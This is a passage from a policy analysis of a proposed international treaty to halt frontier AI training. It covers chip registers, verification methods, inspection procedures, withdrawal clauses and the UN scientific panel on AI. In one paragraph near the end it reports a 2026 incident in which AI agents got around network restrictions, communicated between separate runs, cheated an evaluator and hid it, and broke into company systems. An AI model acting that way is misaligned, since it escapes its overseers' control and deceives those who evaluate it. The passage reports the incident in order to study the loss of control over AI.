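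Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose research limits partly to avoid this, since a ban that kept g close to 1 would let the thresholds stay where they are. Researchers, however, would lose the freedom to publish and teach some of their work. If g is near 3, governments could probably manage for a few years by lowering thresholds. If it is near 16, they would soon have to choose between policing home computers and policing research. Of the four limits, the one on research is the hardest to measure.

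## How compliance would be checked

A state that has stopped its largest training runs will want to verify whether its rivals have stopped theirs. A training run cannot be photographed, but inspectors can count the chips it needs, which only a few factories make. The MIRI draft therefore calls for tracking AI chips from the factory onward, including what they are used for. It relies on interviews, informants and spying to catch what the count misses.

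### From the factory to the data centre

After the agreement enters into force, inspectors would monitor the factories that make two parts of new AI chips: the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. They would also monitor the plants that then test, package and assemble these parts. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are few such sites. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory. Inspectors could tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

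One precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh any vehicle large enough to hold a missile and sometimes X-ray it. An AI chip fits in a bag, so inspectors would have to check production records as well as what passes through the gates. China is building its own chip industry, and other countries could monitor its output only if China let their inspectors in.

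Under the draft, governments must give the agreement's technical body at least 14 days' notice before a chip moves, even within one country, and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. The technical body would normally approve sales between parties to the agreement and refuse sales to anyone else. Chip-making machines are treated more strictly because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined the agreement, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep producing new ones.

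The buyer's government would then enter the chip in a register, with its type, location, serial number and connections to other chips. Each state would submit its first register within 120 days after the agreement takes effect and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, so that owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

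Chips in clusters above the draft's size limit would go to declared data centres, which inspectors should be able to reach from an international airport within, say, 12 hours. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they are, with added security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move them into a manageable number of shared sites.

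All this works best for new chips. Existing chips have no such paper trail, so governments would have to find them through compulsory reports, old sales records and payments to owners who hand chips in. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They calculate that 100,000 of these chips in one place could exceed the draft's limit on the size of training runs in under three hours.

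The draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above sixteen H100s. Under the timetable in an appendix, however, they would register clusters of 100 chips around day 100 and clusters of sixteen only in the second year. An honest government could therefore miss the deadline because it had not yet found every cluster.

Once the chips are in place, the draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already works this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that visits to count chips and install cameras could begin immediately if governments granted access.

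A party that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the agreement's governing council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until it opened, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect register would not show whether anyone was breaking the rules, because the same H100 can run an existing chatbot, which the draft permits, or help train a forbidden model. Most of the technical work on verification is about telling training apart from running a finished model, which is called inference. If inspectors cannot do that at some site, the draft's fallback is to switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but it would interrupt the services that the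 drafters want to preserve.

One way to allow inference but prevent large training runs is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers, of which there can be billions. During inference, a group of chips can communicate mostly within itself and send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but give the group a slow connection to everything else. The group could answer users' questions but could not usefully join a large training run. According to MIRI's mechanisms study, this should take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method works only while training needs fast connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict research into training across scattered computers.

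Other methods measure the work directly. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that data centres install narrow-purpose verification hardware. Each device does only one checking job, so engineers from both sides have less to examine before they trust it. The inspected state needs to know that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspecting state needs to know that nobody has tampered with it.

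*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of device that could be installed alongside existing chips. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the operator has declared. An analog sensor records a physical quantity such as electrical power, which helps inspectors estimate how much computation took place. Power readings reveal less about the code than a network tap does, so they are also weaker evidence of what the chips were doing.

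A third design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. MIRI's mechanisms study estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

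Manufacturers could also build checks into chips. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and the method fails if anyone copies the key. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, but the inspecting state may not trust the company that made the chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand attacks by a competent state.

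The most direct check is for inspectors to repeat some of the operator's work. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, with the code, the data and snapshots of the model before and after each piece of work. After the operator submits the log, inspectors choose some entries to check. For each one, they load the earlier snapshot in a data centre that both sides trust, run the code again and check whether the result matches the later snapshot.

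The log must also be nearly complete. At the H100 speed used earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month, a hundred times the threshold for a banned run in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would have to account for about 99 per cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run. A data centre with 1,000 chips would need a whole month to reach the threshold, so a few missing hours would matter much less.

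Both sides would have to trust the data centre where the re-runs take place, and MIRI's mechanisms study calls that "a tall order". The operator has to send it valuable code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The inspecting state needs to know that the results the computers report are genuine.

One safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden from outsiders. Two states could approve a program that compares the logged result with the re-run and reports only whether they match. For a licensing agreement, the same technique could confirm that a company has released the same model that passed a safety test. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but existing chips may not resist an attack by a well-resourced state.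 The MIRI draft adds simpler precautions. Inspectors can read code and data on site, but the system records what they view and they may not take storage devices away.

### A sampling check, worked through

Inspectors could not afford to repeat everything, so they would have to rely on samples. Suppose an operator divides its log into segments, each covering one hour's work by 1,000 chips, and that n of the segments are part of a prohibited run. Inspectors re-run each segment with probability p. They miss any one prohibited segment with probability 1 − p and miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they detect at least one is therefore:

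1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fill about 700 segments of the log. If inspectors check 1 per cent of the log, by repeating one hour's work in every hundred, their chance of finding at least one of these segments is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent.

This result would not hold if algorithms improved, because negotiators would have to keep lowering the ban's limit to offset the gains. After two years, a run at the new limit would fill only 78 segments if algorithms improved threefold a year, and three if they improved sixteenfold a year.

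| Share of the log checked | Run of 700 segments | Run of 78 segments | Run of 3 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 54% | 3% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 98% | 14% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 27% |

The figures give the chance of detecting at least one prohibited segment, provided that every prohibited segment appears in the log. Re-running the log cannot detect a run on unregistered chips, whatever the value of p, so the reliability of the sampling check depends on how complete the register is.

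Inspectors must also recognise a prohibited segment when they re-run it. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because a dishonest operator could supply misleading code or data. If inspectors who check 1 per cent of the log recognise only one in ten of the prohibited segments they re-run, their chance of catching the 700-segment run falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent. They would have the same chance if they checked 0.1 per cent of the log and recognised every violation.

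The formula also assumes that each segment gives inspectors an independent chance to catch the run. Whether this is true depends on how they choose their sample. If they pick 1 per cent of the world's data centres at random and check everything inside, a run confined to a single data centre has a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed, however long it lasts. Checking a little of the work at every data centre would be more effective, but every country would have to give inspectors access to all its sites.

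Honest operators would sometimes fail the test too. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and two runs of the same program do not always match. If honest operators fail one check in 1,000 and inspectors make 100,000 checks of them a year, the inspectors will have to investigate 100 false alarms. They can reduce that number by allowing a larger difference between the two results, but that makes real violations easier to miss.

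A check need not be perfect to deter cheating. In the earlier payoff table, a country gets 6 if both are careful, 7 if it races alone and 5 if both race. Suppose a country that catches its rival racing starts to race too. A cheat can then expect 7 − 2D, where D is the chance of detection. With these invented numbers, any chance above one half would make cheating worse than being careful, even without a penalty. But the other country must find out early enough to respond, and a very large data centre could finish a banned run in hours.

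### People, satellites and power lines

Technical checks cannot find a data centre that is missing from the register, and they reveal little about research. To learn about either, governments would depend on people who know about it and on outside observation.

Large data centres are easy to spot. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually covers a lot of ground, has its own electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Power lines for such a site are visible even in public satellite images. Some factories use as much electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none contains a data centre. Sixteen H100s are harder to detect because they draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric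 cars.

Under the MIRI draft, parties promise not to interfere with one another's satellite and other surveillance, and not to deliberately hide things from it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar non-interference rule in their 1972 SALT I accord.

The drafters rated how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of different sizes:

| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
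|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity use | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Physical inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

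These are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has tested them on a real search. The rating for whistleblowers looks generous. Hundreds of people, including builders, electricians and cooling engineers, may know about a data centre with 10,000 chips, but perhaps only one or two know about a cluster of sixteen. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

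To make reporting violations safer, the draft would cancel contract terms that forbid it, require anonymous channels, and oblige parties to offer asylum or other protection to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer could report a hidden site to the United States and ask to live there, and an American engineer could do the same in China. Governments that usually treat such people as traitors would have to promise not to punish them.

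Interviews would be the main way to check compliance with the limits on research. American and Chinese officials would question people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. They could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Interviewing 5,000 people is manageable, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI, so officials may not interview the person who has the next important idea.

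The researcher's own government may sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct. But its presence could discourage an honest answer, especially if the government ordered the secret work. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, using agents, intercepted communications and computer intrusions. A government may then have good evidence that it cannot show anyone without exposing its source. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider intelligence findings harder for third parties to verify.

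### What is ready now

Three studies, all available by the end of 2025, examine how much of this governments could do today. MIRI's mechanisms study divides the task by what a state has to prove: where its chips are, that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and that its safety test results are genuine. The study concludes that most of its methods are not ready and will probably need years of research and development. Inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology with more access, for instance by standing in the data centre instead of reading a remote sensor.

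Baker and colleagues separate two questions. Do the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and are there any undeclared uses? They propose six layers of evidence, each largely independent of the others and each meant to address both questions:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Clearest view of the work | Untrusted suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
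| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Need a trusted data centre and further research |
| Whistleblowers | Almost ready to use | Depends on who knows and who talks |
| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May need no cooperation | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

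If the layers are independent, a state has to defeat all of them to hide a violation. Six layers that each had a hypothetical 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance. In practice, some layers could fail together. A state that runs a secret project with a few loyal people weakens the last three at once, and a weakness in the trusted data centre could affect more than one of the technical layers.

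The layers that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably circumvent the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their scheme covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, and its six layers were not designed for much smaller runs. A run with 5,000 H100s for three months takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some sixteen times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

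Harack and colleagues group AI agreements by purpose and assess whether states could verify each kind. States can already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a joint institution gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. They cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but the report estimates that they could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they could verify only limited rules on AI-enabled weapons. The report's statement that many AI agreements "could be implemented verifiably today" therefore does not apply to a limit on frontier training, which is a rule on what data centres compute.

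The Oxford forecast is more impressive because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that the rules might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their proposal combines monitoring devices in data centres with a data centre that both sides have verified and that can process secret information without revealing it. The proposal is still only a design and needs major investment.

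The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage helped to write both the Oxford report and the six-layer study, and Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and MIRI's study. Baker and colleagues released the six-layer study as a working paper before formal peer review. All three studies depend heavily on expert judgement about equipment that nobody has yet built or tried to defeat.

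The forecasts of "a few years" also start from when governments begin a serious effort. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on secure chip features in the year or so after the estimate of two to five years appeared. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with Chinese and American authors, reported that methods still varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. Experts from both countries are working on the same designs, which is useful because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other understands.

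### Transparency and security

Inspectors learn things that their own government could use against the country they visit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state less secure. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot make a deal, even if both would gain from one.

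The chip register, for example, would tell every rival where a country keeps its most important computers. Scher and colleagues favor concentrating chips in a few places partly because other states could disable them more easily if their owner broke the agreement. A government that fears an attack may see the register as a list of targets. The 1991 START I treaty raised a similar problem with missile sites. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates in a classified agreement, which kept them from the public.

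Checking compliance could also expose commercial secrets. Developers of medium-sized models would have to give the technical body snapshots of their models on request. The draft requires the body to protect trade secrets, but also to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian company might reasonably doubt that its model would stay private.

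Technical methods could ease the trade-off by limiting what an inspector learns. For example, an inspector could confirm that a military program is not a large training run without reading the program. But the state must then trust the device used for the check. The trade-off becomes worse if the device can also switch the chips off, which the MIRI draft allows when nobody can verify compliance. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, since a government may not want its rival to be able to switch off its chips.

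The trade-off also depends on how much the agreement restricts. The lower the size limit, the more military and intelligence sites it covers, and for each site a government has to decide whether assurance about its rivals is worth what it gives away.

### Can China's compliance be verified?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks checking compliance is impossible. In September 2026 he compared AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and told Fox News that, this time, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He feared that an agreement would "hand the whole ball game to China". He also predicted on X that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement at all, as Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reported. Whether China would join is a separate question from whether its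 compliance could be checked.

The lack of trust is the weaker half of his objection, because states want verification when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other when they signed their missile treaties, and Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped to make the INF Treaty possible. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

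Sacks has a stronger case on verification, at least for now. Even the Oxford report, which is optimistic about the future, says that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute. His contrast with the Cold War also has some basis, because missiles are bigger than chips and have fewer peaceful uses. If he meant that the United States could not be confident of China's full compliance if the two countries signed the MIRI draft tomorrow, the three studies support him. They give no reason to believe that inspectors could soon find every cluster of seventeen chips or every small research group.

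Satellites can already find the largest data centres. Inspectors could count the chips inside and require chips to stay switched off if nobody could tell what they were doing. These methods would not catch every violation, but they would make a very large secret training run risky. Inspections require access, so China's willingness to admit inspectors matters as much as the technology.

A mutual agreement would require the United States to admit inspectors and prove its own compliance, though Sacks spoke only of checking China. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media demanded that Washington first show that safety rules worked on American companies, the Associated Press reported. To get Chinese sites opened to inspection, the American government would have to persuade its own companies and armed forces to open theirs.

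Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend trials with companies that volunteer, and contests in which experts try to defeat the monitoring equipment. Either government could begin these at home before the two had agreed on anything.

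## The body that would run the agreement, and its response to violations

An agreement needs a body that sets technical standards, receives states' declarations, sends inspectors and changes the thresholds. Inspectors can only report what they find, such as an unregistered cluster of chips, so the body must also decide whether it is a violation and how to respond. In September Guterres asked states to explore an institution that could do part of this work, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The design of such a body depends mostly on who can block a decision and at which stage.

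### The council and the technical body

The MIRI draft sets up two bodies. One of them, the Coalition Technical Body, does the daily work of collecting the chip registers, coordinating inspections, classifying research and keeping the list of approved training methods. A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once.

An Executive Council oversees the technical body. At first, its only members are the United States and China. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. Its members pay the regular costs.

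The council acts only by consensus, so each member can veto its decisions, as well as any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may get seats, but they want few members so that the council can act quickly. If each member had an independent one in five chance of blocking a disputed measure, a council of two would pass it 64 per cent of the time, and a council of five 33 per cent.

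The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. For example, if someone published a method that made small training runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the limits the same day, but a council member that disliked the new limits could let them expire.

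### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The drafters modelled their council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and their challenge inspections on those in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out. The rules in the last two columns below come from the IAEA's statute and inspection agreements and from the text of the convention.

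| | MIRI draft | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 35 states | 41 states from all regions |
| Usual decision rule | Consensus | Simple majority, or two thirds for the budget and some other matters | Two thirds of all council members on matters of substance |
| Short-notice inspection | Needs the council's consensus | Staff can seek access at 24 hours' notice in states that have accepted an additional protocol | Any party can demand one, and three quarters of the council must vote to stop it |
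| Serious breach | Council can call for sanctions or recommend force, and parties can act alone | Board reports it to the UN Security Council | Council can recommend sanctions and refer the case to the UN |

The MIRI council only slightly resembles the IAEA's board. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China voted against the finding, which would have blocked it on a two-member council that worked by consensus.

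Under the MIRI draft, a veto can stop an investigation. In the nuclear and chemical systems, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions, but by then inspectors have usually visited and the board or council has ruled.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection much harder to block. Once a party demands one, the OPCW's council can stop it only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. Yet no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so making inspections easy to obtain does not guarantee that states will request them.

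### A suspected data centre

Suppose an electrician tells the technical body about a warehouse holding 10,000 H100s that do not appear in the host country's register. The technical body passes the report to the United States and China, which check it against satellite images and their own intelligence. A party that is still suspicious can then raise a formal concern with the host.

| Step | Time limit in the MIRI draft | What can stop or delay it |
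|---|---|---|
| Host answers the concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | The host can use all the time allowed |
| Council approves an inspection | None | Either council member can refuse |
| Host opens the site | 24 hours | The host must have approved the inspectors |
| Council finds a violation | None | Either council member can refuse |
| Council orders or recommends a response | None | Either council member can refuse |

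If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the host give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military force.

At the H100 speed used earlier, the warehouse could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level where the ban starts, in just under three days. If the host takes five days to explain, the council decides at once, and the host opens the site a day later, the inspectors arrive on day six. By then the chips could have completed two such runs. The accuser can save five days by asking for an inspection immediately, but a run that was already two days old would still finish before the inspectors got in. Searches at the gate would not stop someone sending the finished model out through a cable.

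The chemical convention would not be much faster. It gives the host country up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the suspected site, which is enough time for these chips to pass the ban's threshold.

The procedure is weakest when the warehouse is in the United States or China, because the host country would then sit on the council, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case. If China refused an inspection, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the draft's article on Protective Actions.

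That article lets any party act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

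The council reviews each action afterwards, again by consensus, so a council member could block a finding that it had acted wrongly. A veto can therefore stop a joint response but not a unilateral one. If the United States or China suspected the other of a violation, its last resort would be to attack the data centres of another nuclear power and trust that power's promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out deters violations. It might, but a government that doubted the promise would hesitate to strike, and its rival, knowing this, would be less deterred.

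A state outside the agreement has not promised to follow it. The draft justifies force against such states as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one.

Borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would make the first veto less damaging. An inspection would go ahead unless most of the council objected, and the accused country would not vote. The rule would not work on a two-member council, because excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. The council would need more members, and the United States and China would each have to accept inspections it could not block.

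### Leaving the agreement

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events, but no other state has to agree with the explanation.

North Korea has used this clause twice. In early 1993 the IAEA, acting on intelligence about undeclared plutonium, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and argued that it owed only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

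Many states do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States considers the country to be in violation of it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The legal dispute did not stop the weapons programme. The treaty's withdrawal clause lets a state build up nuclear expertise and equipment as a member and keep both when it leaves.

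The MIRI draft uses nearly the same words about extraordinary events but is meant to close this gap. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or transfer them to a place the council approves. Officials from the technical body and the council's members would oversee the work, so if the United States left, Chinese officials could supervise the dismantling of American data centres. After leaving, a state would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

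A government that wants to leave the agreement in order to race has little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, make chips that need regular approval from several states to keep working, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

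The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea a good example of how the world can deal with a state that defies such rules, because most countries imposed crippling sanctions on it. But the sanctions failed to make North Korea give up its weapons, as the notes to the draft treaty acknowledge.

### Loosening or ending the limits

States may also want to end the limits because AI has become safe to develop. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only include a procedure for a dissatisfied member to leave.

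Finke proposes a five-year agreement that limits training compute from the start. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which states could safely raise the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. Finke models the agreement on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem first and set binding limits later, but reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

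A state could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to catch up with the leaders and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when it began could resume development in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

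The paper considers several conditions for raising the limits but does not choose among them. States could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe, although governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. They could require a model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one system that no tester fully defeated in about 3,000 hours, but that several people fully defeated within five days once the public could try. States could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one.

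A fixed end date has its own weakness, because developers who expected the agreement to expire would spend the last year preparing their largest training runs.

The MIRI draft has no end date. Some AI safety researchers who prefer slow, supervised development to a halt object that it has no exit plan and that its limits on research would delay the work needed to make AI safe. Its defenders reply that it creates a body able to change the rules once developers have convincing evidence of safety, and that people will be better able to judge such evidence by then.

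Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the halt once safety researchers have been solving relevant problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project exists to proceed with caution. These conditions appear in the discussion around the draft, not in the treaty text. The text provides for a review conference every three years and lets the council amend the agreement by consensus. The council could use this process to end the halt, but the text sets no criteria for when it should.

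The two proposals also differ in what happens if states cannot agree. Under the MIRI draft the halt continues, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely. Under Finke's plan the limits end, so a state that wanted to resume development could refuse an extension. A government's choice between them would depend on whether it was more worried about restrictions lasting too long or ending too soon.

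### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a body that assesses evidence about AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets its membership at 40, with no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual report and can also publish briefs on subjects it chooses. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

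The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will not set rules or enforce standards, according to its *FAQ*. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its mandate. The resolution gives it no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. The General Assembly may reconsider its terms at a review in 2027.

Within these limits the panel is fairly independent. UN officials do not review or approve its findings. Ressa said its first report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it could delay warnings about new dangers on which scientists still disagree.

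In September 2026 the panel published a brief on loss of control, by which it means that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The brief examines an incident at OpenAI between May and July in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. During the company's cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

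The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can keep control of more capable agents (panel press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might happen. It offered governments options drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than recommendations.

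The panel relied on what the two companies disclosed, an outside investigation by the research organisation METR, and other published research. A treaty body could require developers to hand over such evidence. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for requiring incidents to be reported to an international body, even if governments reject limits on training.

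The panel could also assess whether safety methods work, which would help the organisation that Finke proposes. The panel would need a new mandate from the General Assembly to specify the conditions for raising the limits.

### The danger of concentrated power

Even a panel without powers has met resistance. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration objected to how the UN chose the panel's members, and that the administration's representative, Lovelace, said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This concern would be much stronger with a body that could stop training runs.

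The veto in the MIRI draft addresses part of the objection, because China could not pass a rule against American wishes. But the United States would still lose some of its freedom to act. A Chinese inspector, for example, could refuse to approve an American company's medium-sized training run.

Other countries have a stronger complaint, since the veto protects the United States and China only from each other. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need approval from both the United States and China, while Brazil would have no vote on the rules. The council could also amend the agreement for every party without asking the other countries to ratify the change, whereas amendments to the IAEA's statute need acceptance by two thirds of its members. The other countries could suggest amendments and attend the review conferences, but the draft gives those conferences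 no power to overrule the council. A country that left in protest would have to give up its large chip clusters.

The agreement could also give governments more power over their own citizens. Officials would keep track of where AI researchers work, and states would have to punish banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They suggest setting narrow legal limits on the powers, making their use transparent and putting them under the control of several states. But the draft has no court or appeals body where a researcher could challenge a ban on their work.

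The main defence of the proposal is that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument is persuasive if such a system is likely soon. But if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the monitoring for years to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

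Negotiators could reduce the danger without slowing the body down much. The Director-General could keep the 30-day emergency power while permanent amendments went to all the parties for ratification. Independent judges could hear appeals against research bans after the bans took effect. Sharing the power to approve inspections would be harder, because the two states whose data centres matter most would have to give up their vetoes.

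## Which states would have to consent

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no duties for an outside state unless that state agrees to them in writing. The one exception is custom: if states follow a rule for long enough because they regard it as law, it can also bind states that never signed the treaty containing it. The United States, for example, never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as custom. Custom usually takes years to form, so it would do little to restrain an AI developer in a country that had refused to join.

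An AI agreement needs the consent of the states that could otherwise continue frontier development or help someone else to do so. Any two states could sign and ratify a binding AI treaty, but without those states it might achieve very little. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, entered into force in January 2021 after 50 states ratified it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

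### The states that could defeat the agreement

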